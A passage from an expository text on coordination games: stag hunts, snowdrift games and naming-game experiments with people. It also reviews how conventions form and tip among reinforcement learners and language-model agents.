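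Seven sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Students could change their action at any moment during each two-minute period, and their earnings accumulated continuously. Each period began with randomly assigned actions. When everyone played against everyone else, the share of students playing hawk rose from one half to two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. The group earned about 55% of the highest possible total, close to the predicted 55.6%.

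Oprea and colleagues found that most individuals tended to specialise, some mostly playing hawk and others mostly dove, rather than switching constantly between the two in the right proportions. A stable mixture of actions can therefore come from people with fairly fixed habits.

The same students also played a version that divided them into halves and matched each person only with members of the other half. They did not know which version they were playing. By the end of a period, the share of hawks was on average 60 percentage points higher in one half than in the other.

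A snowdrift game can have conventions if there are two separate groups. One group can play hawk while the other plays dove, and nobody gains by deviating alone. Either group can be the hawks, and chance helps decide which. When the random starting actions put one group above two-thirds hawks and the other below, and the first group had also been the hawks in the previous period, it kept that role about 90% of the time. When the starting actions favoured the opposite roles to those in the previous period, each outcome was about equally likely.

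Knowing the other player's payoffs could affect a selfish person's choice in a stag hunt, because it helps them predict what the other player will do, but it should not affect their choice in the prisoner's dilemma. An experiment in the supplement to *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues, compared the two games. People played 40 rounds with changing partners, seeing either both players' payoffs or only their own.

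Seeing both payoffs helped people reach the best joint outcome in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, most people defected when they saw only their own payoffs. The improvement when they saw both payoffs suggests that some people care about their partner's payoff or hope to encourage cooperation. Information about payoffs can therefore affect behaviour without changing g(x), so a rise in cooperation after people learn more about each other's payoffs does not show that the game is a stag hunt.

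### Short sessions and fixed groups

These sessions are long enough to show which way a group moves from its starting share, but usually too short to show what happens after thousands of rounds. Suppose that ten people play the main stag hunt, and in each round each person has a 4% chance of making a mistake and otherwise chooses the best reply. On average, the group would take about 160 rounds to leave the stag convention, which an experiment might just be long enough to show, but about 3.6 billion rounds to leave the hare convention.

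Most sessions involve fewer than thirty people, so a few unusual participants can decide the outcome, and the clearest comparisons use only three or four sessions per game. A result of 50% stag may mean that half of every group hunts stag, or that half the groups settled on stag and half on hare. Players typically know the payoffs exactly, while people outside the laboratory may disagree about what the stag is worth.

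Players stay for the whole session, so there are no newcomers like those in the dormitory model. Everyone has watched the convention form, and most deviations come from people who know what the group is doing.

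## Experiments on forming and overturning a convention

A laboratory stag hunt tests both how a group comes to agree and how people weigh a better payoff against a safer one. Researchers use the naming game to study agreement alone. Two people see the same picture of a face, and each types a name for it without knowing what the other will type. They earn money if the names match and lose money if they differ. Each then gets a new partner and names the same face again. Players don't see what the whole group is doing and earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

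In the version that Centola and Baronchelli describe in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), players earned $0.50 for a match and lost $0.25 for a mismatch. If only two names are in use, R and P are both 0.5 and S and T are both −0.25. The payoff advantage g(x) is then 1.5x − 0.75, and the threshold is one half. All names are equally good if everyone uses them, and equally safe, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours any of them, and none corresponds to stag.

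### Who meets whom

Centola and Baronchelli recruited people online and put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96. Some groups formed a ring, in which each person met only the two people nearest them on each side. In others, each person had four fixed partners chosen at random from the group. In the rest, anyone could meet anyone. Participants saw the same screens in every case, and did not know how many people were playing or how many they might meet.

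People on the rings began to agree sooner. In some rings of 24, half of all meetings produced a match by round 4. But the match rate never rose above 75% in 25 rounds, because different stretches of the ring had settled on different names. The groups with four scattered partners got stuck in the same way. In these two kinds of network, the most popular name reached about a third of a group on average and never more than 45%.

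When anyone could be paired with anyone, people coordinated less well in the early rounds because they rarely met the same partner twice and could not form local habits. Yet in every group of 24, one name passed 60% by round 12, and everyone was using it by round 20 to 22. The single group of 96 took about as long.

When people meet at random, the rate of matching equals the sum of the squared shares. On a ring, the two can differ. If the leading name has 30% of the group, the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed 0.28, however often neighbours match.

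Unlike on Ellison's ring, neither convention is risk-dominant here, so a border between two names can stay where it is for a long time.

Two results suggest that people did not just settle on a name that was already popular outside the game. In every group where people could type any name, they tried more names than there were people in the group. Two further groups chose from a fixed list of ten names, shown in a different random order to each person, and behaved in the same way as the others.

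In a fully mixed group of 48, Centola and Baronchelli saw the acceleration that the replicator equation implies for equally good options. One name broke away by round 16, then grew faster and drove the others towards extinction. This is detailed evidence from a single group, and Young showed that several mechanisms can produce an accelerating curve. The comparison between networks is stronger evidence because the incentives and the information were the same in every network. It suggests that a lead matters only if people throughout the group can notice it.

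### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the same game to study how a convention ends. They let ten groups of 20 to 30 people, 194 participants in all, agree on a name. Then a "committed minority" of people working for the researchers began to use a different name, and kept using it whatever their partners did. The participants could not tell who these people were.

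The ten groups formed five pairs, and one group in each pair had a smaller committed minority than the other. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In the five groups with a minority below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other people were using the new name at the end, and people who had tried it usually went back to the old one. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

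The return to the old name does not fit a contagion model, in which a few users of the new name would slowly convert everybody and nobody would go back. Selection removed the new name when it was rare and spread it when it was common, as it does on either side of a threshold.

#### Why a quarter is enough when the threshold is a half

In this experiment a match earned $0.10 and a mismatch cost $0.10, so the payoff threshold was again one half. That threshold alone doesn't explain how a quarter of the group can overturn the old name.

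*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) uses a model to explain how a committed minority can overturn a convention. In the model, people use the name that was most common among their last 12 partners, a rule that predicted about 80% of the participants' choices. If 25% of the group is committed to the new name, there is about a 3% chance that most of a person's last 12 partners were committed, counting half of the ties as majorities. Someone with such a majority switches too, which makes the new name slightly more common and the next switch slightly more likely.

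Let C be the committed share, x the total share using the new name and F(x) the chance that it was the more common name among 12 partners. The group comes to rest when

x = C + (1 − C)F(x)

At C = 20%, the group rests at x of about 21%, so hardly anyone outside the minority uses the new name. As C grows, this resting point rises until it disappears at C = 24.2%, and everyone then ends up using the new name. Centola and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations of large groups.

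When the minority is just above the tipping share, the spread of the new name slows near the former resting point, where a little under a third of the group uses it, and then speeds up. In the simulations, minorities of 25% to 30% did not always overturn the convention within 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, but they nearly always did within 100.

A share of just over 10% is enough to tip the convention when people remember only four meetings, but about 40% is needed when they remember 100. As memory gets longer, people are less likely to see a misleading sample by chance, and the tipping share moves closer to the payoff threshold.

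The equation also applies to stag hunts if each person chooses the better action given what their last 12 partners did. The table shows how many committed people it would take to change the convention in a large group.

| Change of convention | Payoff threshold for the new action | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Between two equally good names | 50% | 24% |
| Hare to stag, R = 4 | 67% | 43% |
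| Stag to hare, R = 4 | 33% | 10% |
| Hare to stag, R = 6 | 40% | 14% |
| Hare to stag, R = 8 | 29% | 8% |

In the main stag hunt, a tenth of the group could end the stag convention by stubbornly hunting hare, while more than two-fifths would have to hunt stag at a loss to establish it. Centola and colleagues simulated thresholds of 67% and 33% as a preference for one name over the other. A minority could still overturn the convention when people valued the old name twice as much as the new one, and less than 10% of the group was enough when people preferred the new name.

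Centola and colleagues did not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates ranged from 10%, in simulations of language, to 40%, in studies of women in organisations. They also noted that people outside the laboratory are often attached to their customs, whereas participants had no reason to be attached to a name invented half an hour earlier.

### Predicting where a group tips

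Experiments with committed people can show what happens after somebody starts a change, but not whether anyone would start one, because committed people ignore their payoffs. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports an experiment without confederates, in which 1,020 students played in 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Then people's payoffs changed one by one so that they earned more from green, until everyone would have been better off if all had switched.

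Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society chose the other colour. Suppose a share q chooses green and the penalty is p times the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so the average penalty is p(1 − q)². For someone who chooses blue it is pq². If green pays b more than blue before penalties, green is the better choice when b is greater than p(1 − 2q), or

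q > 0.5 − 0.5b/p

This is the payoff threshold. By choosing b and p, Andreoni and colleagues set it at 43%, 30% or 23%.

| Threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Set by the players, 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

In the societies that changed, the share choosing green rose gradually until it reached the threshold and then rose quickly. This is the clearest measured example of a convention spreading faster once it is established. The gradual change in payoffs alone cannot explain this pattern, because payoffs changed in the same way in the societies that stayed with blue.

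Once everyone preferred green, it was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in all of these conditions, because every threshold was below one half. Yet all six societies with a 43% threshold stayed with blue. In a session of this length, the starting point mattered more than risk dominance, as the long waiting times in the mutation models would suggest.

#### Who goes first

The payoff threshold gives the point at which an ordinary person gains by following. The first few people to choose green lose money, and they do it only if they think it will bring the change forward. In the model that Andreoni and colleagues tested, a person who expects to speed up the change by γ rounds is willing to switch when the share already choosing green reaches

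0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p

A person will go first if this is zero or less. With the threshold at 43%, b/p is 0.14, so a person would have to believe that switching alone would bring the change forward by about six rounds. With the threshold at 30%, one and a half rounds would be enough. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the players' choices that γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. Given those estimates, about 1% of people would go first at the 43% threshold and more than half at the 30% threshold.

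The model predicts change when the threshold is below about 35% and no change when it is above, and its predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 societies in the table. Some of that success comes from fitting γ to the same experiment, but the model also did well when the researchers estimated γ from half of the conditions and predicted the rest. It correctly predicted the result in all ten groups studied by Centola and colleagues.

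Andreoni and colleagues then kept the threshold at 43% and tried to change what people expected. When players could state their preferred colour in a poll, five of six societies changed convention. When they learned which colour most people had come to prefer in other societies, four of six did. Making the society smaller, or rewarding the people who had chosen the winning colour for longest, produced change in three of six.

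Showing everyone all the others' choices at once led to only one change, and fewer people tried to start one, probably because they could see that nearly everybody still chose blue. More information can also make a convention slower to form. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) found that pairs of people took longer to settle on a shared ranking of colours when they had more information.

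The first people to switch away from blue tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. When players set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially after paying a large one. The higher penalty protected them from losses during a transition but kept the society at the worse convention.

### Moving and remembering

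Real minorities can also move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people on a grid or a small-world network (a ring with some long-distance links). Ordinary people stay in place and adopt whichever behaviour was most common among their neighbours over the last few steps. Committed people never change their behaviour, but they sometimes swap places with a neighbour. The model has no payoffs.

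If the committed people stay put, they need to be about 25% of the population. If they move even slightly, they need roughly a tenth of that. The grid may explain this. Each person has four neighbours and no memory, so a two-by-two block of converts can survive after the committed people leave. Each convert has two neighbours who follow the new convention and two who follow the old one, and a tie doesn't make anyone switch. The committed people can then start or enlarge other blocks, while nobody moves around promoting the old convention.

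A longer memory raised the share needed to overturn the convention, though each extra step of memory mattered less than the one before. Giving the population more time lowered that share, and in most settings the minority eventually won. In principle, the minority also eventually wins in the model of Centola and colleagues, because the only permanent state is the one in which everyone uses the committed people's name, but a small minority would take almost forever to win. A tipping share should therefore be stated with a time limit.

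The 25% for people who stay put matches the laboratory figure, but the match is not much evidence for either model because they produce the figure in different ways. One relies on fixed neighbours, and the other on chance samples from a mixed group.

### Conventions among language models

Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can also play the naming game. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that populations of these models agreed on a name without central guidance. The populations favoured some names even when the individual agents, tested alone, showed no preference, which the researchers called collective bias. They also found that small committed minorities could overturn an agreed name.

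In populations of Llama-3.1-70B agents, the bias was so strong that a group that had agreed on the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. This resembles the unequal mutation rates of Bergin and Lipman, though here the two conventions have the same payoff.

#### Are the models only remembering the experiment?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may be reproducing a known result of the naming game from their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game, advised repeating whatever had just worked, and predicted rapid agreement on one name. They also argued that the rules made agreement trivial, because after a match an agent keeps only the name that matched.

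Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the rule about keeping a matching name is standard in the naming game and produces agreement only within a pair. Different pairs match on different names, so the group could not agree if agents stuck to the first name that matched.

The advice Barrie and Törnberg obtained was also for playing against one partner. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced a single player or a population, every answer was a single player. A memorised script also would not specify which name a population should choose, or that it should abandon a settled name when a minority insists on another.

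These replies make it unlikely that the models were simply acting out a published result, but training could still have a smaller influence. The agents in such a population are usually copies of one model, so they may start the game preferring the same names and hardly need to negotiate.

#### A benchmark against human results

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether populations of language model agents form conventions, using twelve open-weight models. Each population had 24 agents, which chose from ten names and remembered their last five meetings. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Six did so within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. In the five of these with full records, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first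 twenty meetings.

Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list in a different order. The agents of each of those five models still agreed, and all five models settled on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings. So the models shared a preference for the name itself, and giving every agent the same order had hidden some of the negotiation. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before. Whether a model could identify the experiment from its instructions did not predict how it behaved, which also counts against the idea that models recite what they have read.

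Bin Tareaf also ran the minimal naming game, a simple simulation without language models, which took a median of 2,076 meetings to reach agreement. With shuffled lists, the models that agreed were between 2 and 28 times faster than the simulation. People in the fully mixed groups of 24 were faster than it too, agreeing after 20 to 22 rounds, or about 240 to 264 meetings. Beating the simulation therefore does not by itself distinguish the models from people.

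The models differed from people more in how they abandoned a convention. In one run with Qwen3-32B, which Bin Tareaf chose as an illustration, six committed agents among 24 converted everyone after 162 meetings, or 13 to 14 per agent. Across the benchmark, two models tipped when 20% of the agents were committed and five needed 30% or more, so none of the seven thresholds fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two other models kept their convention even when 40% of the agents were committed.

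Agents that remember five meetings should be easy to tip. If each agent used the name most common among its last five partners, the equation above gives a tipping share of about 17%. The two models that tipped at 20% are close to this, but most of the others kept the old name long after this rule would have made them switch. The twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and stronger models may behave differently.

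## Stag hunts played by AI agents

In a naming game no name is safer than another, so those experiments do not test whether AI agents would give up a safe payoff for a better one that depends on the others. A stag hunt does test this, and researchers have had AI agents play it in different ways:

- Two programs play each other thousands of times, and each learns from the rewards it receives.
- Language models read the rules and the history of the game, then choose an action in each round. Agents that earn little stay in the game and need not copy those that earn more.
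- Strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs, and new strategies appear from time to time.

Only a population with selection and mutation tests the evolutionary theory directly. Agents that learn from rewards come close, because repeating actions that earned high rewards approximately follows the replicator equation, but no new players join a pair of learners. A language model's first choice comes from its training and instructions, so a group of language models that hunts stag from the first round did not have to cross a threshold to start cooperating.

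### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought higher rewards. In 2018 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed that programs trained this way can get stuck on the safe action in stag hunts. They also showed that the group is more likely to settle on hunting stag if just one of the programs is trained to increase its partner's rewards as well as its own.

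The payoffs of the main stag hunt may explain why. To a player who values both players' payoffs equally, hunting stag is worth 8 and hunting hare 3 if the partner hunts stag. If the partner hunts hare, they are worth 3 and 4. Such a player does better by hunting stag when the partner is more than one-sixth likely to do the same, while the threshold for a self-interested player is two-thirds. A player who values both payoffs is therefore slower to give up on stag, which gives a self-interested partner time to learn that hunting stag together has a higher payoff.

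Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, paired three kinds of program in games of 50,000 rounds. A standard reinforcement learner represented an AI agent, and the other two programs simulated people. The "learning human" also learned from experience but gave losses more weight than equal gains. The "aware human" was given the payoffs at the start and chose the action that would be best for it if the other player made their best reply.

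Their stag hunt had R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, so its threshold was one half and neither convention was risk-dominant. Most pairings reached stag, partly because of the design. Three of the six possible pairings include an aware human, which always hunts stag because it expects its partner to make the same choice, giving it 3 for stag and 1 for hare. A learner paired with it earns 3 from stag and 2 from hare, so it learns to hunt stag too.

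Two standard learners, by contrast, settled on hare. When they could remember the last two rounds, each hunted stag about half the time. Selection would drive a large population away from an even split in this game, because one half is the threshold. The learners may have stayed there because they had come to value stag and hare equally, and the program chooses partly at random between actions with almost equal learned values. Learning humans mostly reached stag when paired with each other or with standard learners, but some pairs ended at hare or at the even split, depending on what the learning human counted as a loss.

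Waldner and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game with the same programs. Almost every pairing in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection. In the snowdrift game without memory, most pairings ended with one player cooperating and the other defecting. Reward learners therefore mostly played the three games differently, in line with each game's best replies. In the clearest failure, two aware humans in the snowdrift game each expected the other to cooperate, so both defected in every round.

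### Language models with and without messages

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a stag hunt. A model that hunted stag earned 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise, while a model that hunted hare always earned 3. If each of the other three independently hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 10p³ on average, which is more than 3 when p is above 67%.

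Groups of four different models never cooperated when they could not communicate, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing. Groups of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them. The most common word was "stag".

A promise to hunt stag is easy to believe in this game, because a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. In the main stag hunt, hare hunters compete with each other, so a player who intends to hunt hare has a reason to promise stag, and one-word messages might work less well.

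Messages had a different effect in a public goods game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each player could contribute to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, and could then pay to punish others. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Agents who had signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

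In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, play 20 rounds without exchanging messages. A hare was always worth 12, and a stag was worth 20 to each hunter if all ten hunted it and nothing otherwise. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other nine, choosing independently, is more than 94% likely to hunt it.

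After each round, the agents learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare. The researchers also let some agents see what specific other agents had done, and varied the number of these links from none to all 90 possible. The group coordinated on stag under nearly every arrangement. The same agents also played a public goods game, in which seeing more of what others did lowered everyone's earnings because agents copied low contributions.

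| Stag hunt | Hunters needed | How likely each other agent must be to hunt stag | What happened without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models, Madmoun and Lahlou | 4 of 4 | 67% | No cooperation |
| Two pairs of related models, Madmoun and Lahlou | 4 of 4 | 67% | 52% cooperation |
| Ten copies of one model, Ilami and Heydari | 10 of 10 | 94% | Coordination on stag |

The agents did best in the game where hunting stag requires the most confidence in the others, so the payoffs cannot explain these results. A more likely explanation is that copies of one model tend to reason alike. If one copy reads the rules and decides on stag, the others probably will too, so the group hardly needs to coordinate. The intermediate result for pairs of related models fits this explanation.

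The wording of the instructions may also have mattered. Madmoun and Lahlou described hare to their agents as the safe, low-risk outcome, while Ilami and Heydari told theirs that the hunt succeeds when enough agents cooperate. The two studies also used different models, so they don't show how much each difference contributed.

### When agents cannot rely on what they are told

Agents outside a laboratory may receive false or incomplete information about one another. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied groups of two to five agents. They tested seven models, and all the agents in a group ran on the same one. The agents chose in turn, and each could see the earlier agents' reported choices. Some of these reports were false, and the program also used the false choices to decide whether the hunt had succeeded.

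In the setting that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, three of five agents had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed. It succeeded 97% of the time when one agent's report was false and 12% of the time when four were. If the program had counted the choices the agents actually made, the figures would have been 97% and 78%, so most of the drop came from how the program counted choices. The agents with true reports chose stag less often as false reports became more common, but the decline was gradual.

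The success rate fell sharply once false reports affected more than two of the five agents, because the hunt fails when three agents who chose stag appear as hare hunters. That threshold comes from the rules of the game, so it is weak evidence of a tipping point in how the agents decide.

The agents seemed to respond to the public record. On average, when the share of earlier reports that said "stag" was 10 percentage points higher, agents were about 5 points more likely to choose stag. Liu and colleagues also compared the choices with a simple rule that uses the reports to estimate how likely others are to hunt stag, then picks the action with the higher expected payoff. The rule matched 83% to 85% of choices, depending on how it used past rounds. Models therefore often act as if they had a threshold, although one of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, matched the rule only 62% of the time. The study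 had no groups of five with entirely true reports, so it could not measure the full effect of false ones.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) returned to the four-player game in which the hunt succeeds only if everyone takes part. With reliable messages, four models hunted stag together in 77% of rounds. When one agent's messages were unreliable, nearly all the others hunted stag in the first round, but fewer than half did in the second. Some models kept hunting stag even though the hunt could no longer succeed, and others switched to hare for good. Each model usually responded the same way in groups of different sizes.

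Cooperation also collapsed when every agent was honest but the researchers told them that they could see only some of the messages. When the researchers hid the same messages without mentioning it, the agents cooperated almost perfectly. El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents become cautious when they know that something is hidden from them. However, the instructions that didn't mention hidden messages also left out the number of players. Even when no messages were hidden, the agents hunted stag together in 100% of rounds with these instructions and 70% with the explicit ones, so the wording accounts for some of the difference.

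### The three games side by side

If AI agents responded to payoffs as selection does, the same agents would settle on a convention in the stag hunt, a mix of cooperation and defection in the snowdrift game, and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Two studies had language models play all three games.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave each copy of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, one of 16 personality descriptions based on the Myers-Briggs types. Every type played 20 rounds against every other, with no selection. The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game had the payoffs used throughout this text, and the stag hunt had R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, which gives a threshold of one-third.

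de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, placed 40 agents on a small-world network. Each agent had a probability of cooperating, which changed in every step under three influences: neighbours who earned more, the agent's own payoff and the advice of a language model. Their stag hunt was the main stag hunt, and their snowdrift game had T = 4 instead of 5. The agents began with an average probability of 55%, and the researchers made 15% of them defect partway through.

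The table compares the cooperation in each study with what the replicator equation predicts for a large, well-mixed population. The prediction starts from 50% cooperators for the first study and 55% for the second.

| | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the payoffs of Qiu | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Average between pairs, Qiu | 52.7% | 52.8% | 49.0% |
| Prediction for the payoffs of de Curtò and de Zarzà | 0% | 50% | 0% |
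| Average over the last ten steps, de Curtò and de Zarzà | 64.0% | 61.5% | 60.0% |

The predicted differences hardly appeared in either study. Agents cooperated about equally often whether the payoffs rewarded matching the other player, doing the opposite or always defecting.

#### Personality prompts instead of payoffs

In the first study, the agents' behaviour depended mostly on their instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated 76% of the time and agents with a "thinking" personality 22%. Without any information about personality, agents cooperated only 7% of the time. Hiding the earlier rounds from the agents hardly changed the average. The overall figure was near one half mostly because Qiu used equal numbers of feeling and thinking types.

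However, payoffs differed between games. Feeling types earned more than thinking types in the stag hunt and less in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game the difference was not statistically significant, although in theory defectors should have the advantage in a mixed population with 53% cooperators. If the types with higher payoffs had replaced the others, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma would have begun to diverge in the predicted directions.

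Qiu also placed 50 agents on networks. When every agent had four neighbours, both agents cooperated on 59% of links in the stag hunt, 57% in the snowdrift game and 48% in the prisoner's dilemma. On a small-world network with many random links, the figures were 52%, 44% and 37%. Cooperation was lower with random links in all three games, whereas in simulations by Roca and colleagues, network structure often had opposite effects on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

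Clustering is unlikely to explain why agents cooperated more in the regular network, although Qiu suggests that tight clusters protected cooperators. The regular network had few triangles, with a clustering coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a lightly rewired network where agents cooperated less.

#### An update rule that favours cooperation in every game

The agents of de Curtò and de Zarzà did respond to payoffs, but in an unusual way. The part of the rule that handles an agent's own payoff moves its probability of cooperating towards

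1/(1 + e^(−0.8(payoff per meeting − 2)))

A high payoff makes an agent cooperate more, whichever action earned it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector who earns 5 from each cooperating neighbour moves towards cooperating 92% of the time. In the stag hunt, hare hunters who earn 2 from one another move towards hunting stag half the time, so the hare convention cannot last even without mutation.

A rough calculation shows how much of the result this explains. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate and the language model's advice has no effect, the probability of cooperating settles where it equals the formula above, at about 59% in the stag hunt, 50% in the snowdrift game and 58% in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma settle at almost the same probability even though their best replies differ.

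de Curtò and de Zarzà interpret the stag hunt result as a move towards the payoff-dominant convention. But 64% is only 9 points above the starting average, slightly below the two-thirds threshold and within 4 points of the prisoner's dilemma. Each game also had only one run. Replacing the language model made far more difference than changing the game. With DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B as the adviser, agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 34% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for Llama-3.3-70B.

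The researchers also found something like a threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. Without the forced defections, populations that began with an average probability of cooperating of 25% ended at 40% cooperation, and those that began at 40% ended at 69%. Selection on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma cannot produce a threshold, and the rough calculation gives only one resting point, so the language model is the likely source. It may have advised cooperation more often when neighbours were already cooperating. The researchers tested larger groups only in the prisoner's dilemma, where final cooperation was 62% with 60 agents and 57% with 80.

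### Selection on strategies written by language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?*, Richard Willis and co-workers (2025) ran a more direct test. They asked language models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated how populations of these strategies would evolve. They found that the success of the aggressive and cooperative strategies depended on which model had written them.

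The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than a one-shot stag hunt, but part of the result may carry over. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the starting mixture of strategies can matter in both. The particular strategies probably do not carry over, because a good strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has to deter exploitation. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hare hunter gains nothing from a partner's stag hunting, so there is no exploitation to deter.

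#### Newcomers with a preference

Mutation is unlikely to be neutral when language models supply the newcomers. The models in the studies above hunted stag anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the instructions and whether they could send messages. Suppose newcomers replace members of a large population at a rate v, and a newcomer hunts stag with probability m. The share of stag hunters then changes at the rate

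dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x) + v(m − x)

The earlier mutation equation is the case where half of newcomers hunt stag (m = 1/2) and v = 2u. In that case, the stag convention in the main stag hunt disappears when v exceeds about 0.21. If newcomers always hunt hare, it disappears when v exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. If newcomers always hunt stag, the stag convention survives at every value of v, and the hare convention disappears when v exceeds 1/3. The models' default behaviour can therefore determine the convention even when hare is risk-dominant.

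#### Why a control without selection matters

If a simulated population of language-model agents ends with 97% hunting stag, selection may have favoured stag, or newcomers may already have hunted it because of the model's habits. Researchers can separate the two by rerunning the population with the same newcomers but letting agents copy each other regardless of payoff. Without selection, the share hunting stag in a large population settles at the share among newcomers. The effect of selection is the difference between the two runs.

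de Curtò and de Zarzà did not run this control, but they made a similar comparison. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, agents followed only the language model's advice and took no account of payoffs. Over ten runs with different random starts, final cooperation in this version did not differ significantly from that in the full version. When agents instead used only the copying part of the rule, without their own payoffs or any advice, cooperation fell to 11%, close to what theory predicts for a prisoner's dilemma. Agents who chose completely at random cooperated 49% of the time.

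The advice-only populations became static, while the full version kept fluctuating in nine of the ten runs. The researchers took the fluctuations as a sign that the population was adapting. In the main run, cooperation varied with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points over the last ten steps. But 40 agents who each cooperate independently with a probability of 60% would vary about as much by chance. With 400 such agents, the variation would be about 2.5 points, so a larger population would make it easier to see whether anything other than chance was affecting cooperation.

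## Observed cases among microbes, animals and societies

To identify a stag hunt among yeast, monkeys or farmers, an observer must show that an action's advantage rises as more of the group takes it, turning from negative to positive at a threshold. The observer must also show that the group does better when everyone takes the action than when nobody does. A single record of an action spreading is rarely enough to establish any of this, because an S-shaped rise and a uniform final state can also occur in other situations.

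### Testing for a threshold

The most direct test is to start several groups at different shares, keep everything else the same and see which way each group moves. If selection follows the replicator equation, an action's average payoff advantage over a period is the change in its log-odds divided by the length of the period. In the main stag hunt, a population takes 2.42 units of time to go from 70% to 80% stag. The log-odds of stag rise by 0.54, so its average advantage is 0.22, between g(0.7) = 0.1 and g(0.8) = 0.4.

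| | Cooperators start rare | Cooperators start common | All cooperate, compared with all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | They lose ground | They gain | Better |
| Plain coordination | They lose ground | They gain | No better for everyone |
| Snowdrift game | They gain | They lose ground | Better |
| Prisoner's dilemma | They lose ground | They lose ground | Better |

For two types to coexist stably, each one's advantage when rare must turn into a disadvantage as it becomes common. In *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli*, bacteria that formed small colonies competed with a different type from the same vessel. The small-colony type did better when rare than when common in most of the eleven vessels, but its advantage turned into a disadvantage in only three. In the others, the switch may happen at frequencies the researchers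 didn't test, or not at all.

Two starting shares may also be too few, because a real payoff advantage may not change linearly with the share. *Which games are growing bacterial populations playing?* describes a gut bacterium that grew better as *E. coli* became more common, up to a point, beyond which more *E. coli* harmed it.

### The dispute over yeast

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose if its cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it produces, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Making the enzyme uses resources, which a cell can save by making none and living on the sugar its neighbours produce.

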